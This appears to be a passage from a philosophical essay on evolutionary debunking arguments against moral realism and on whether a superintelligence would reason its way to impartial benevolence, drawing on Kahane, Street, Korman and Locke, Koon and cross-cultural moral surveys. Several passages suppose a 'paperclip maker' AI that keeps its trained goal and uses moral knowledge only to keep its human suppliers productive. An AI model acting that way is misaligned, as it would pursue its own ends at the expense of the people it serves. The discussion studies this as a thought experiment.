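Even if benevolence survives the evolutionary argument, there may be nothing for it to promote. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that the principle of universal benevolence doesn't specify what is good for anyone, so if I give a stranger 15 units of well-being, the principle doesn't specify what a unit is. They mention one possibility, that only the autonomous action of moral agents is good in itself. The principle would then require no concern for an animal that feels pain but isn't a moral agent.

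Most people would begin to fill this gap with the belief that pain is bad. Kahane argues that few beliefs are easier to explain by natural selection. As Street says, we need only imagine how many descendants a creature would leave if it relished the feeling of its bones breaking. Kahane concludes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer face a dilemma:

- If a good evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, it discredits the belief that pain is bad along with partiality.
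- If it doesn't discredit a belief, we can still believe that pain is bad, but partiality and egoism survive too.

In their 2012 article, de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply briefly that if evolution can explain every theory of well-being, no theory gains an advantage, and we can choose between them on other grounds. Kahane compares this to cult members disagreeing about why their leader is great. If they discover that brainwashing produced all their opinions of him, they shouldn't simply resume the argument, because they no longer have any reason to think he is great.

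Kahane considers several other ways to avoid this problem. One is to deny that selection explains why we think pain is bad, but the case against partiality depends on that explanation. An urge to put my own good first won't affect my behaviour unless I have some idea of what is good for me. Selection must therefore have favoured self-concern together with beliefs about pain, pleasure and death.

Perhaps selection pushed us to believe that pain is bad and reason then confirmed it. But many people think that reason also confirms their special duties to their children, and Sidgwick thought it confirmed egoism. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer say that these people are mistaking an evolved feeling for a rational insight, someone can say the same about the belief that pain is bad.

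A third-factor reply has a similar drawback. It would assume that pain is bad and use that assumption to explain why evolution led us to a true belief about it. A defender of partiality could argue the same way from the assumption that parents owe more to their own children.

One could also give up moral realism. Street's constructivism would protect the belief that pain is bad, but it would also protect partiality, since most people's attitudes favour their own families. That would make universal benevolence harder to defend. Singer once told Kahane that he would be inclined to give up realism if he could find no answer to Street.

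The last and most tempting option is to say that we are directly aware that pain is bad. When I burn my hand, I seem to be aware of the pain's badness without inferring it, as Nagel's appeal to the awfulness of pain suggests. This would distinguish pain from partiality, since nobody is directly aware in this way that their own children matter more than others.

Kahane doubts, for several reasons, that introspection can show me that my pain is bad. Such introspection would be quite unlike the general reasoning that supposedly reveals universal benevolence. It can tell me that I'm in pain and what the pain is like. But for realists like de Lazari-Radek and Singer, the badness of pain is a necessary truth that any reasoner could know, and it is hard to see how I could observe such a truth by looking inward. Natural selection would also have made me believe that my pain was bad whether or not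 I had observed its badness.

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, defends the tempting route by questioning the evolutionary story. He points out that a creature that already hates pain gains little by also believing that pain is bad, so we need to explain the hatred. Kahane and Street seem to assume that injuries hurt from the start and that selection made animals hate the feeling. Bramble suggests that early animals may have hated pain before injuries caused it. When a random mutation made injuries painful for some of them, those animals avoided injury better and left more descendants. Selection would then explain why injuries hurt but not why we hate pain, and we might hate it because it really is bad.

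Bramble admits that pain and our hatred of it could instead have evolved together as an alarm, in which case the debunking explanation would still work. He finds this implausible because any feeling could have served as the alarm, whereas pain seems to *deserve* our hatred.

This isn't very convincing. Pain that feels as if it must stop would work better as an alarm than a feeling we merely prefer to avoid, so selection could explain that aspect of pain too. It is also hard to see why early animals would have been able to feel pain before it had anything to do with injury. Bramble shows that the usual explanation assumes more than Kahane suggests, but that explanation still looks more likely than Bramble's.

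### A mind with no evolved values

Suppose that a superintelligence accepted de Lazari-Radek and Singer's condition about origins and applied it to everything people value. It would stop trusting the belief that pain is bad, and probably the beliefs that pleasure is good and that people benefit from getting what they want. It might keep universal benevolence. Kahane suggests a few ideas about the good life that could survive alongside it, because they would not have helped our ancestors reproduce:

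- ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths
- celibate communion with God
- a Nietzschean ideal of beauty and excellence that might even revel in pain

A benevolent superintelligence with one of these views might try to make everyone live as a hermit, and would not regard anyone's agony as bad in itself. Kahane adds that further research might trace these ideals, too, to evolution or some other unreliable source. The superintelligence would then know that everyone's good counts equally, but not what that good consists of.

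Kahane thinks most people, including Singer, would reject such a view because they are certain that suffering is bad. That is probably sensible, but it uses a strong intuition to reject an argument's conclusion, which Singer has spent much of his career criticising other people for doing.

The paperclip maker would face this problem without having to discard any evolved values, because it never had any. Even if it could see by reason alone that everyone's good counts equally, it would still have to find out what is good for people. It could easily discover that they hate pain and want to live. But it would also know how natural selection had produced those attitudes, and it could not work out from universal benevolence whether to trust them.

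## Can moral realists explain how evolved minds came to know moral truths?

Moral realists face a similar problem about people. Natural selection gave us our hatred of pain, so they have to explain why we can still trust our belief that pain is bad. Some of their explanations would apply to any good reasoner, but others apply only to creatures with a history like ours, and so give us much less reason to expect a superintelligence to be benevolent.

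### Survival, rights and pleasure

Beliefs usually match facts because the facts help cause them, just as a thermometer matches the temperature because heat moves the mercury. But many realists don't think that moral truths cause anything, and no realist thinks that believing pain is bad makes it bad. Enoch (2010) therefore argues in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* that the most serious version of the challenge is to explain why our beliefs about value correlate with truths that are independent of us.

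Enoch suggests that a single factor explains both why we hold certain moral beliefs and why they are true, just as two clocks can agree because the same person set them both. Philosophers call this a *third-factor reply*. Enoch's factor is the value of survival. In a passage that Vavova quotes in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, he assumes only that survival, or whatever else evolution "aims" at, is "at least somewhat good".

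Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, show how such a reply would defend the belief that feeding one's children is good:

1. Survival is good, and feeding children helps them survive, so feeding them is good. This could not easily have been otherwise.
2. Parents who believe that feeding their children is good are more likely to do it, so selection favours the belief. This could not easily have been otherwise either.
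3. So in any situation that could easily have arisen, feeding one's children is good and parents believe that it is.

Philosophers call a belief *safe* if it could not easily have been wrong. The parents' belief is safe by this reasoning even if no moral truth ever influenced anyone.

Erik Wielenberg starts from rights instead. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, his third factor is a set of evolved cognitive faculties, such as reason, that helped our ancestors survive and also allow us to believe that we have rights. Wielenberg adds that, if rights exist at all, anyone with certain cognitive faculties has them. A creature that can think "I have rights" would then be correct.

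Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, tries to avoid assuming any moral truth by arguing from two cases. In the first, pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for whoever feels it. Ancestors who enjoyed nutritious food, sex, status and their children's welfare pursued these things more vigorously and left more descendants. We inherited their pleasures and came to judge the same things good. In that case our judgments tend to be true, because the things are pleasant and pleasure is usually good. Selection didn't have to favour detecting value that already existed, because by making eating pleasant it both made eating good and led us to think so.

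Now suppose that pleasure is not usually good or pain is not usually bad. Then many of our beliefs are false, including the belief that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin. A realist who expects widespread error in this case is right so, as Skarsaune argues, this expectation is no objection to realism.

Street would object that realists can't appeal to pain, because a sensation that nobody minded would not be pain, so pain's badness depends on our attitudes. Skarsaune answers that she conflates disliking a sensation, feeling an urge to stop it and judging it to be bad. An animal with no concepts can dislike a sensation without judging it to be bad. Realists such as Nagel and Parfit accept that pain involves dislike or aversion. They claim only that when someone is in pain, the pain's badness doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it.

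This is a good answer to Street, but the argument from cases doesn't explain how we could tell which case we are in, which is what a debunker most wants to know. It also gives little support to impartial concern. Skarsaune assumes only that pleasure is good *for the person who enjoys it*, and a rational egoist would agree. His account might explain how I know that my children's happiness is good for me, but not how I could know that a stranger's happiness matters as much.

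Skarsaune thinks that evolution influences our beliefs less when pleasure and pain are not involved. For example, Christian ethics rejects returning harm for harm, and most people he knows reject treating outsiders worse. He concludes that selection influenced us most where it led us towards the truth. That is plausible for hunger and injury. But many people who reject contempt for outsiders still think they owe more to their own children, and few of them expect to change their minds.

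### Do these replies assume what they need to prove?

Every third-factor reply relies on a moral claim, and debunkers question all our moral claims. Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, compares a realist who checks her moral intuitions by consulting them to an astrologer who reads in the stars that her horoscopes are reliable. Koon regards third-factor replies as a more sophisticated version of the same mistake. If you learn that a drug has impaired your mathematical reasoning, you can use what you know about drugs to work out how badly, but you shouldn't rely on your mathematical intuitions to do so.

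Vavova points out that we can't show that perception is reliable without relying on perception either. We can test our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside everything we have learned from any of the senses, we have nothing left to test them with. We would also have to set aside the theory of evolution, since scientists used their senses to discover it. So a debunker who demands independent support for every belief ends up doubting everything, for reasons that have nothing to do with evolution.

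Korman and Locke agree that the charge of circularity fails. They argue that if we could never rely on a belief that someone else disputes, meeting one "unruly philosophy major" would leave us with no justified beliefs. We are entitled to trust perception and memory until we find a reason not to, and they see no good reason to treat moral judgment differently. Moon's *Debunking Morality* also rejects the charge, drawing on a parallel debate about whether evolution undermines atheists' trust in their own reasoning. Klenk's *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* (2017) disputes Moon's defence of third-factor replies.

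The comparison with perception doesn't fully answer Koon, because the rule about the drug applies only when we already have evidence that an ability is unreliable. Vavova herself finds a rule of this kind plausible, but she rejects the demand that we justify our beliefs independently before anyone has given us a reason to doubt them. So the disagreement is about whether evolution gives us such a reason.

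Korman and Locke think that realists who use third-factor replies supply a reason to doubt moral beliefs by conceding that moral truths have no influence on them. They illustrate this with Jack, who sees a streak in a physicist's cloud chamber and believes that a proton caused it because some Martians told him so. He then learns that the Martians know no physics and said "proton" only because they like the sound of the word. A deep law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have told him anything else.

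Jack should obviously stop believing what the Martians told him, because he has learned that his belief has nothing to do with what causes the streaks. Yet he could argue, like the defender of parental feeding, that his belief is safe. Protons cause such streaks by a law of nature, so this could not easily have been false. The Martians could not easily have said anything different, so he could not easily have believed anything different.

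The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane has asked how a discovery could oblige us to give up beliefs without threatening our judgment that those beliefs were bound to be true. Korman and Locke answer that the discovery does threaten that judgment, because it removes our reasons for making it, even though it doesn't show that the judgment is false. Jack assumed that protons cause the streaks in order to show that his belief was safe, and he is no longer entitled to assume this.

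One difficulty is that we often know things that don't cause our beliefs. When I see a fire in the fireplace, I know that smoke is coming out of the chimney, even though that smoke has no effect on me. Korman and Locke suggest that a belief about a subject must have an explanatory connection to *some* facts about that subject. My belief passes this test because I have seen smoke come out of chimneys before. They admit it is hard to say exactly what counts as a belief's subject. For example, a belief about tomorrow's sunset is connected to facts about past sunsets but not to any facts about the future.

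Even without an exact rule, Jack's case is a serious problem for third-factor replies. A realist can say that in the moral case, unlike Jack's, survival connects the belief to what makes it true. But this reply relies on our belief that survival is good, and moral truth didn't influence that belief either. Korman and Locke conclude that realists need an account on which moral facts help to explain moral beliefs, but they don't conclude that debunking succeeds.

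### A third factor for paperclips

If a third-factor reply works for humans, selection for survival happened to push our ancestors towards some true beliefs about value. A machine trained to make paperclips would not have received that push. Its beliefs about value would be true only if its training had pushed it towards something that really is good.

The machine could also use the same defence. If its training left it believing that paperclips are good, it might reason that its engineers were bound to reward this belief, because machines that held it made more paperclips. Since paperclips are good, it would conclude, it could not easily have been wrong. We would reply that the premise that paperclips are good is false, but the machine would find it as obvious as we find the goodness of survival. Third-factor replies may protect a mind's confidence in what it already believes, but they don't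 help it discover that its starting beliefs were wrong.

Skarsaune's account implies that if a machine with feelings enjoyed making paperclips, making them would be good for it, and its belief that this was good for it would be true. The machine would gain some moral knowledge, which a machine without feelings would not, but it wouldn't have learned anything about how to treat people.

Wielenberg's account depends less on evolution, because the faculties that guarantee rights might do so regardless of how a mind acquired them. A machine that could think of itself as having rights might therefore have them. If it understood why, it could infer that people have rights too, since they have the same faculties. This is the most promising of the three accounts for human safety, but it assumes that the faculties confer rights, and the paperclip maker has no evident reason to accept that.

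### Moral insight as a by-product of intelligence

Parfit and the philosopher Michael Huemer, like de Lazari-Radek and Singer, argue that moral insight is a by-product of general intelligence. Unlike third-factor replies, this idea predicts that a better reasoner would be better at ethics, whether or not it evolved. But it faces the same problem as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument, because selection didn't weed out inaccurate judgments about independent moral truths. We need some other reason to think that judgments produced this way are accurate.

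We can also explain moral thinking as a by-product of other abilities, without supposing that it reveals moral truths. McKay discusses Marcus Arvan's theory that our ancestors evolved abilities such as planning ahead and taking another person's perspective. They used these abilities to work out which rules served their own long-term interests, then taught the rules to their children. On this theory, morality did come from intelligence. But McKay argues that the rules would probably reflect what our ancestors wanted, and that a cleverer machine reasoning the same way might produce rules that reflected its own goals.

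It isn't obvious what independent evidence could favour Parfit and Huemer's explanation over one like Arvan's. To show that intelligence helps with ethics, we would have to mark people's moral answers against a set of moral beliefs. If clever people turned out to be more impartial, this would count as success only if impartiality were correct.

Agreement between minds with different starting points would be better evidence, and Huemer appeals to the long historical shift towards liberal values. The strength of such evidence depends on whether the minds are independent. Suppose each of two minds has a 10 percent chance of arriving at universal benevolence for reasons unrelated to its truth. Both will do so 1 percent of the time if they are independent, but 10 percent of the time if one copies the other. In the second case, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one mind's opinion.

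The ideal test of Parfit and Huemer's explanation would be a mind that shared none of our values and had read none of our books about ethics. If such a mind initially valued only paperclips, studied only physics and mathematics, and then concluded that everyone's good counts equally, their explanation would be much more plausible. It would be much less plausible if many such minds became brilliant at everything else but never reached that conclusion.

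### Is ethics like mathematics?

*Against Coercion* holds that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will align. Mathematics seems to be the realist's best example. We never physically encounter numbers, yet we know a lot about them, and a machine with no human upbringing could learn the same things.

McKay answers, as he did about physics, that selection favoured true beliefs about simple quantities. An ancestor who added one lion behind a bush to another behind a tree and got zero would not have lived long.

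Clarke-Doane argued in 2012 that this explanation doesn't require any truths about numbers. The ancestor only needs to be right about the lions. If exactly one lion is behind the bush, exactly one is behind the tree, and they are different lions, then there are two lions. That is a truth of logic, and it would hold even if numbers didn't exist. So anyone who thinks numbers exist independently of us has to explain how evolved minds came to know about them, much as moral realists have to explain moral knowledge.

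Guzmán (2026) extends this point in a dissertation on Street's and Joyce's arguments. Both rely on cases where a belief helps survival without tracking truth, and he argues that such cases also occur in mathematics, logic and our standards of good reasoning. Debunkers must then either give a principled reason for singling out ethics or accept a scepticism so general that it defeats their own argument.

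Koon grants that realism about morality and realism about standards of reasoning are probably either both true or both false, but takes this to count against both. Like Street, a debunker can hold that standards of good reasoning depend on human minds and practices, and still use them without contradiction. Debunkers could take a similar view of numbers, but the lion example suggests that they can't treat all of logic this way, because an ancestor who reasoned illogically about lions really would have been in danger.

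Realists sometimes add that basic moral truths, like those of mathematics, are necessary, so they could not have been false. Korman and Locke use an example to show why this doesn't help. Lois has a powerful intuition that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. She then watches a video in which a hypnotist tosses a coin to decide which way to influence her, and then gives her that intuition. If the conjecture is true, it could not have been false, but she should still suspend judgment because her intuition came from a coin toss.

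Lois could then look for a proof. If she found one, others could check each line, and it would no longer matter why she first believed the conjecture. Nobody has anything as useful for the axiom of benevolence. We can check whether a moral argument is valid, as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did with Gewirth's, but that won't persuade anyone who rejects a premise.

Mathematical proofs also need premises, and mathematicians have sometimes disagreed about them. Euclid assumed that through any point not on a straight line there is exactly one parallel to that line. Mathematicians later found that they could deny this and still have consistent geometries. They could study all of these geometries without deciding which was correct. When physicists needed to know which one describes actual space, they could take measurements.

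We can't treat universal benevolence and egoism as two interesting systems in the same way, because in the 10-for-15 case I must either help the stranger or refuse. Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) draws a similar contrast between science and conclusions about what is good or what we should do. Two communities of scientists might describe the world with different basic concepts and both speak truly, leaving only the question of whose concepts are more natural. Suppose we speak of "good" and the paperclip maker speaks of "clip-good", meaning that something leads to more paperclips. Both of us could describe the world accurately, but we would still have to decide who gets the steel.

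The comparison with mathematics supports a more modest expectation than the one in *Against Coercion*. Humans and machines can agree about theorems because they can check the same steps from the same axioms. They would agree about ethics for a similar reason only if they shared moral axioms, and a machine could excel at mathematics without accepting any of ours.

### If morality is about cooperation

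*Naturalist* realists think that moral facts are ordinary facts about things such as cooperation or well-being. Such facts can influence what people believe, which is what Korman and Locke think realists need. On David Copp's theory, roughly, a moral rule is correct if it belongs to the code that would best help a society meet its needs, including cooperation among its members. Groups whose rules served those needs tended to do better, so evolution may have led people towards approximately correct rules. Koon doubts whether a view like Copp's clearly counts as realism, but on such a view ordinary evidence can bear on moral questions.

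Artiga, in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account against Street's charge that her own explanation is simpler because it leaves moral facts out. Artiga has three answers:

- Street's dilemma starts by assuming realism, so she can't count the existence of moral facts as an extra cost.
- If simplicity is the only objection, evolution adds nothing to it. Someone who rejects angels because they are unnecessary doesn't need a further argument that our beliefs about angels fail to track them.
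- If moral facts are a kind of social fact, they add nothing to what everyone already believes in.

Artiga's first answer isn't very convincing. I believe the Moon exists, but an explanation of my headache is still simpler without it. Similarly, Street can grant that moral facts exist and object that the explanation doesn't need them. The answer about social facts is much stronger. Facts about who cooperates and who cheats plainly affected how many children our ancestors had, and people who noticed those facts had an advantage. Artiga claims to have shown only that the objections to the tracking explanation fail, not that the explanation is true.

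McKay agrees that debunking arguments would be "toothless" if someone could reduce moral facts to ordinary ones, but he doubts that anyone will. Discovering that a rule helps people cooperate is easier than showing that this makes the rule right. Koon argues that judgments about what makes things good or bad come from the same evolved instincts as the rest of our moral judgments, so a debunker can question them too.

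Naturalism also doesn't guarantee impartiality. Darwin's bees cooperate extremely well without being impartial. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* lists parochialism, bias towards one's own group and aggression under threat among the attitudes that evolution and culture have favoured. A code that allowed people to rob weak neighbouring societies might serve their own society's needs very well. A naturalist could reply that the relevant society is all of humanity, or all beings that can suffer. This would bring the theory much closer to universal benevolence, but the naturalist would have to justify drawing the boundary there.

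For a superintelligence, moral knowledge is easier to acquire under naturalism than under any other form of realism. The paperclip maker wouldn't need moral intuition or the right evolutionary history. It could study human societies and work out which rules help them flourish. On the naturalist's theory, it would then know what is right, but it might use this knowledge only to keep its human suppliers productive.

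### Can debunkers show that we are mistaken?

Realists may not need to explain their moral knowledge if nobody can show anything wrong with it. In a passage that Koon quotes, Vavova argues that debunkers can't show this without making moral assumptions. Debunkers say that the moral beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce differ from the true ones, but they can't compare the two without assuming something about which moral beliefs are true.

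*The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* turns this kind of objection into a dilemma for debunkers. Either we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or we have a reason and can correct them. For example, if we may assume that all people matter, we can see that evolution misled us about outsiders and try to treat them better.

Koon replies that we can sometimes discover that we are unreliable about a subject without knowing anything about it. In one example, a child named Luke has a disease that makes him completely insensitive to moral considerations. He hears the word "morality" on television and asks his mother whether he is a good judge of it. She truthfully says no. Luke now has good reason to distrust his moral judgments, although he has no idea what morality is. Similarly, if we discovered that aliens had implanted our moral instincts to make us obedient, we should stop trusting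 those instincts. We wouldn't need to assume that obedience is bad, because we could suspend judgment about that as well.

Koon also compares the evolution of morality to spinning a roulette wheel with 38 pockets, each containing a moral code that contradicts the other 37. At most one code can be entirely true, so the chance of landing on a completely true code is at most 1 in 38. You can work this out without knowing what any of the codes require.

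Koon argues that human evolution resembled roulette, using chimpanzees and bonobos as evidence. The two species share 99.6 percent of their genes, but chimpanzees are violent and dominated by males, while bonobos are more peaceful and groups of females hold power. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces the difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River but were absent on the bonobos' side. Koon argues that if a few thousand gorillas could make such a difference, small changes in our own ancestors' circumstances could have left us with very different moral beliefs.

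The roulette argument is a good answer to the claim that debunkers must assume something about morality, but it is weaker evidence that our considered beliefs are unreliable. Chimpanzees and bonobos behave differently, but we don't know how much their values would still differ if both could reflect on them. Moral codes can also conflict on some questions and agree on others. If nearly every social species that learned to reason would condemn gratuitous torture, the roulette argument gives us no reason to doubt that such torture is wrong.

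Koon makes an exception for the tendencies to see one's own pain as bad and to love one's own children. Selection would favour these in almost any circumstances, so they don't depend on chance as the result of a roulette spin does, although a debunker can still say that selection favoured them for reasons other than truth. De Lazari-Radek and Singer hoped that evolutionary arguments would undermine egoism and partiality but spare universal benevolence. The roulette argument does nearly the opposite, since it spares concern for oneself and one's own family.

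Philosophers still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. *Three Problems for the Evolutionary Debunking Argument* argues that debunkers can succeed only by assuming or separately establishing their anti-realist conclusion. Guzmán likewise argues that neither Street nor Joyce adequately supports the inference from a belief's origin to whether it is justified. Koon's examples suggest that this inference is sometimes legitimate, and Jack's Martian example makes it hard to deny that *some* discoveries about a belief's origin should make us give it up. A realist can reasonably go on trusting her moral beliefs while this dispute continues, but she can't yet point to an agreed explanation of how she came to know they are true.

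Vavova's objection is more useful to people than to the paperclip maker. If we may rely on some of our moral beliefs, we can use them to find errors in the rest, and designers can use them to judge what training has done to a machine. The paperclip maker could use the same method, but it doesn't start with the belief that people matter.

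## Does more reasoning bring people to agree, or to care about more others?

Nobody has tested whether minds with very different starting values would independently reason their way to universal benevolence. But psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have studied how people reason about ethics, and their work bears on whether reasoning makes people agree and whether it makes them care about more others. Reasoning could do one without the other, since people might all conclude after careful thought that they owe strangers nothing, or some might come to care about strangers while the rest still disagreed.

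### Parfit's hope and its rival

Parfit thought that realists who rely on intuition must show that people would largely agree if everyone knew the relevant non-moral facts, reasoned well and were free of distorting influences. If many people still couldn't see the moral truths we think we see, we would have to believe that only we can see them, and Parfit asks, in a passage Chappell quotes, "How could we be so special?"

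In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit tried to show that three rival theories agree about which acts are wrong once philosophers put them in their best form. They look for these principles:

- **Kantians:** principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws
- **Rule consequentialists:** principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them
- **Contractualists:** principles that nobody could reasonably reject

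Parfit argued that these principles are all the same, and compared the three groups to people climbing one mountain from different sides. The groups would still disagree about *why* an act is wrong. T. M. Scanlon, the leading contractualist, also doubted that the theory Parfit called Kantian was really Kant's.

Even if Parfit was right that the three theories converge, a rational egoist could reject all three. His argument assumes that everyone could rationally choose the principles that are best from an impartial point of view, even when those principles are worse for them, and the egoist denies this. So Parfit may have shown that people who already accept some form of impartial morality disagree less than they thought, but not that reasoning would lead anyone else to accept it.

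Many leading philosophers also remained unconvinced by Parfit's arguments. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volume III* describes the book as his attempt to explain how such brilliant people could resist them, partly by showing that they disagreed with him less than it seemed. In 1984, Parfit had also argued that people had worked on ethics without religious constraints for only a short time, so it was too early to conclude that they would never agree.

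John Doris and Alexandra Plakias predict the opposite in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008). They argue that some moral disagreement is *fundamental*, meaning that it would survive even under ideal conditions. If they are right, a realist has to explain why some ideal reasoners miss the truth.

### Why ordinary disagreement proves little

Suppose Ann and Ben both think the state may execute murderers only if this saves more innocent lives than it takes. Ann believes each execution prevents five murders, and Ben believes it prevents none. They disagree about the death penalty but not about ethics, and a good study of deterrence could settle their disagreement.

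Other moral disagreements come from self-interest. A landlord and a tenant may disagree about rent control because each wants more money. Some disagreements may be only apparent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), people who accept polygamy and people who condemn it might each be judging what suits their own society, based on a shared principle that leads to different rules in different circumstances.

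Ordinary agreement can mislead us in the same way. Ben and a third person, Carla, might both oppose the death penalty, Ben because he thinks it saves no lives and Carla because she thinks the state must never kill. If new evidence showed that executions save lives, they would no longer agree.

To find out whether a disagreement is fundamental, researchers therefore have to rule out these other causes. The philosopher Richard Brandt tried this in the 1950s by living among the Hopi people of the American southwest. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, kept them on strings as pets, and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death, but his informants held neither belief. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in a basic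 attitude.

Doris and his colleagues rely more on work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen (1996) on honour in the American South. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* explains, many white southerners descend from herders. A thief can drive off a herd in a night, so a herder far from any police needs a reputation for answering insults with violence. Nisbett and Cohen argue that the attitude outlived the herds, and two of their experiments support this:

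- **Letters to employers.** They wrote to hundreds of businesses as a 27-year-old job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief.
- **An insult in a corridor.** A man bumped into white male students at the University of Michigan and swore at them. The stress hormone cortisol rose about twice as much in insulted southerners as in southerners whom nobody had insulted. The insult made little difference to northerners.

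Northerners and southerners seem to agree on the relevant facts, including that the man in the bar was insulting the applicant. Southerners also don't seem to be making exceptions for themselves, since the employers sympathised with a stranger from Michigan. Doris and his colleagues conclude that the disagreement might persist even if both sides were fully informed and impartial.

That is possible, but these experiments are weak evidence for it. An employer can forgive a killer and still think the killing was wrong, and hormone levels don't show what a student would believe after a year of reflection. In *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, Simon Fitzpatrick questions whether such studies identify disagreements that realists cannot explain away. Many realists think good moral reasoning involves making one's moral beliefs consistent, which nobody asked the employers to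 do.

Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser (2010) provide a better example. They found that rural Mayans in the Mexican state of Chiapas judged it no worse to cause a harm by acting than to cause the same harm by failing to act. Urban Mayans nearby and Western internet users thought acting was substantially worse. Another team compared ten societies and found that intent to cause harm mattered a great deal in some of them, including both of the Western ones, and little or not at all in others.

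These differences are about which features of an act count, so they are harder to blame on factual errors or self-interest. But they don't show which way reflection would push people. Utilitarians also deny that harming someone is worse in itself than letting the same harm happen. With enough thought, some of the Western internet users might come to agree with the rural Mayans.

All these studies examine people in ordinary conditions, so their conclusions about ideal conditions are guesses. Canal-U's *The persistence of moral disagreement* says that much depends on exactly how the ideal conditions are described. If they include sharing the right starting values, agreement follows trivially, but if they include only logic and knowledge of facts, the paperclip maker might satisfy them perfectly.

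### What people already agree on

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for moral rules that all cultures share. They thought morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting other people's property.

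They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for passages that linked any of these to moral approval or disapproval. Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* puts the number of sources at more than 600. In 961 of 962 cases, people judged the behaviour good. The exception was Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly. Vridar's *Universals of Morality (without God)* (2024) quotes Whitehouse's explanation that such theft was a courageous display of dominance, so it followed the rule about bravery even though it broke the one about property.

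In *Moral universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used software to search descriptions of another 196 societies for words related to the seven rules, and again found most of the rules in most societies. The original result is therefore very unlikely to have depended on which 60 societies the researchers chose.

The studies are good evidence that human moralities have a common core, but that core is not universal benevolence. The rules about relatives and one's own group favour some people over others. A village that praised men for bravely raiding its neighbours and sharing the loot fairly at home would support the theory. Curry told Quartz that "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code", but societies can share all seven rules and still disagree about whom the rules protect and which rule takes priority when two conflict.

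Psychologists have also found a common pattern in *sacrificial dilemmas*. In the best-known ones, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can pull a switch to divert it towards one person or, in another version, push someone off a footbridge into its path. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2020) found that people in every country accepted the switch more than the push, though the share who accepted each sacrifice varied a lot between countries. Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) tested 27,502 people in 45 countries and found that using physical force on the victim made a sacrifice less acceptable in every group of cultures.

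Professional philosophers follow the same pattern. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed, 63 percent would pull the switch and 22 percent would push. They were much more divided about moral theory. About 32 percent accepted or leaned towards deontology, which judges acts partly by duties and rights, 31 percent towards consequentialism and 37 percent towards virtue ethics. About 62 percent favoured moral realism and 26 percent opposed it. Dung reports that 25.88 percent of specialists in metaethics opposed it, so specialising does little to remove that disagreement.

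Ethicists agree more about practical questions than about theories. *Ethics data* presents two surveys of their views. The larger one covered 364 philosophers, most of them ethicists, recruited through advertisements on philosophy websites. Among those with an opinion, 91 percent thought abortion should be legal in the first three months of pregnancy, but only 51 percent thought so for the last three. Among philosophers who knew the literature on punishment well, 85 percent opposed capital punishment. But respondents split almost evenly over the best general theory of ethics. The smaller survey was sent to 136 ethicists at randomly chosen American institutions, and the 48 who replied gave similar answers.

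Ethicists might agree because they reason well, or because similar people become ethicists. *Bioethicists Today* offers some support for the second explanation. It found that bioethicists are demographically less diverse than other academics. They are also more likely than the American public to think abortion permissible and less likely to accept paying organ donors. According to *Survey*, a summary of the same research, 824 of the 1,713 bioethicists contacted took part, and 87 percent of those who took part thought abortion permissible. If many of them already thought so as students, their agreement is weak evidence about what reasoning does.

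The disagreement about moral theory also matters more for a superintelligence than for a hospital ethics committee. Utilitarians and Kantians can agree that a doctor should not lie to a patient, but they may disagree completely about whether to rebuild human brains for maximum pleasure, which no doctor can do but a superintelligence might.

### Are ethicists better at ethics?

If reasoning improves moral judgment, professional ethicists should have steadier judgments than other people. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this by giving philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order should not affect whether an act is wrong, but it influenced all three groups' judgments by about the same amount. The order also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

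In a further study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made some participants wait and think about other ways of describing the case before answering. This did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these dilemmas or already had a settled opinion.

These results count against trusting a moral belief simply because it still seems right to an expert. They are less discouraging about superintelligence, because a machine could consider the dilemmas in every possible order and check whether its answers changed. Any changes would show that some answers were unreliable, but the machine would still need a way to decide which to keep.

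In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked whether ethicists *behave* better than other professors. They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields about matters such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood, calling their mothers and answering students' emails. They could check some answers against records or direct tests. Ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any issue.

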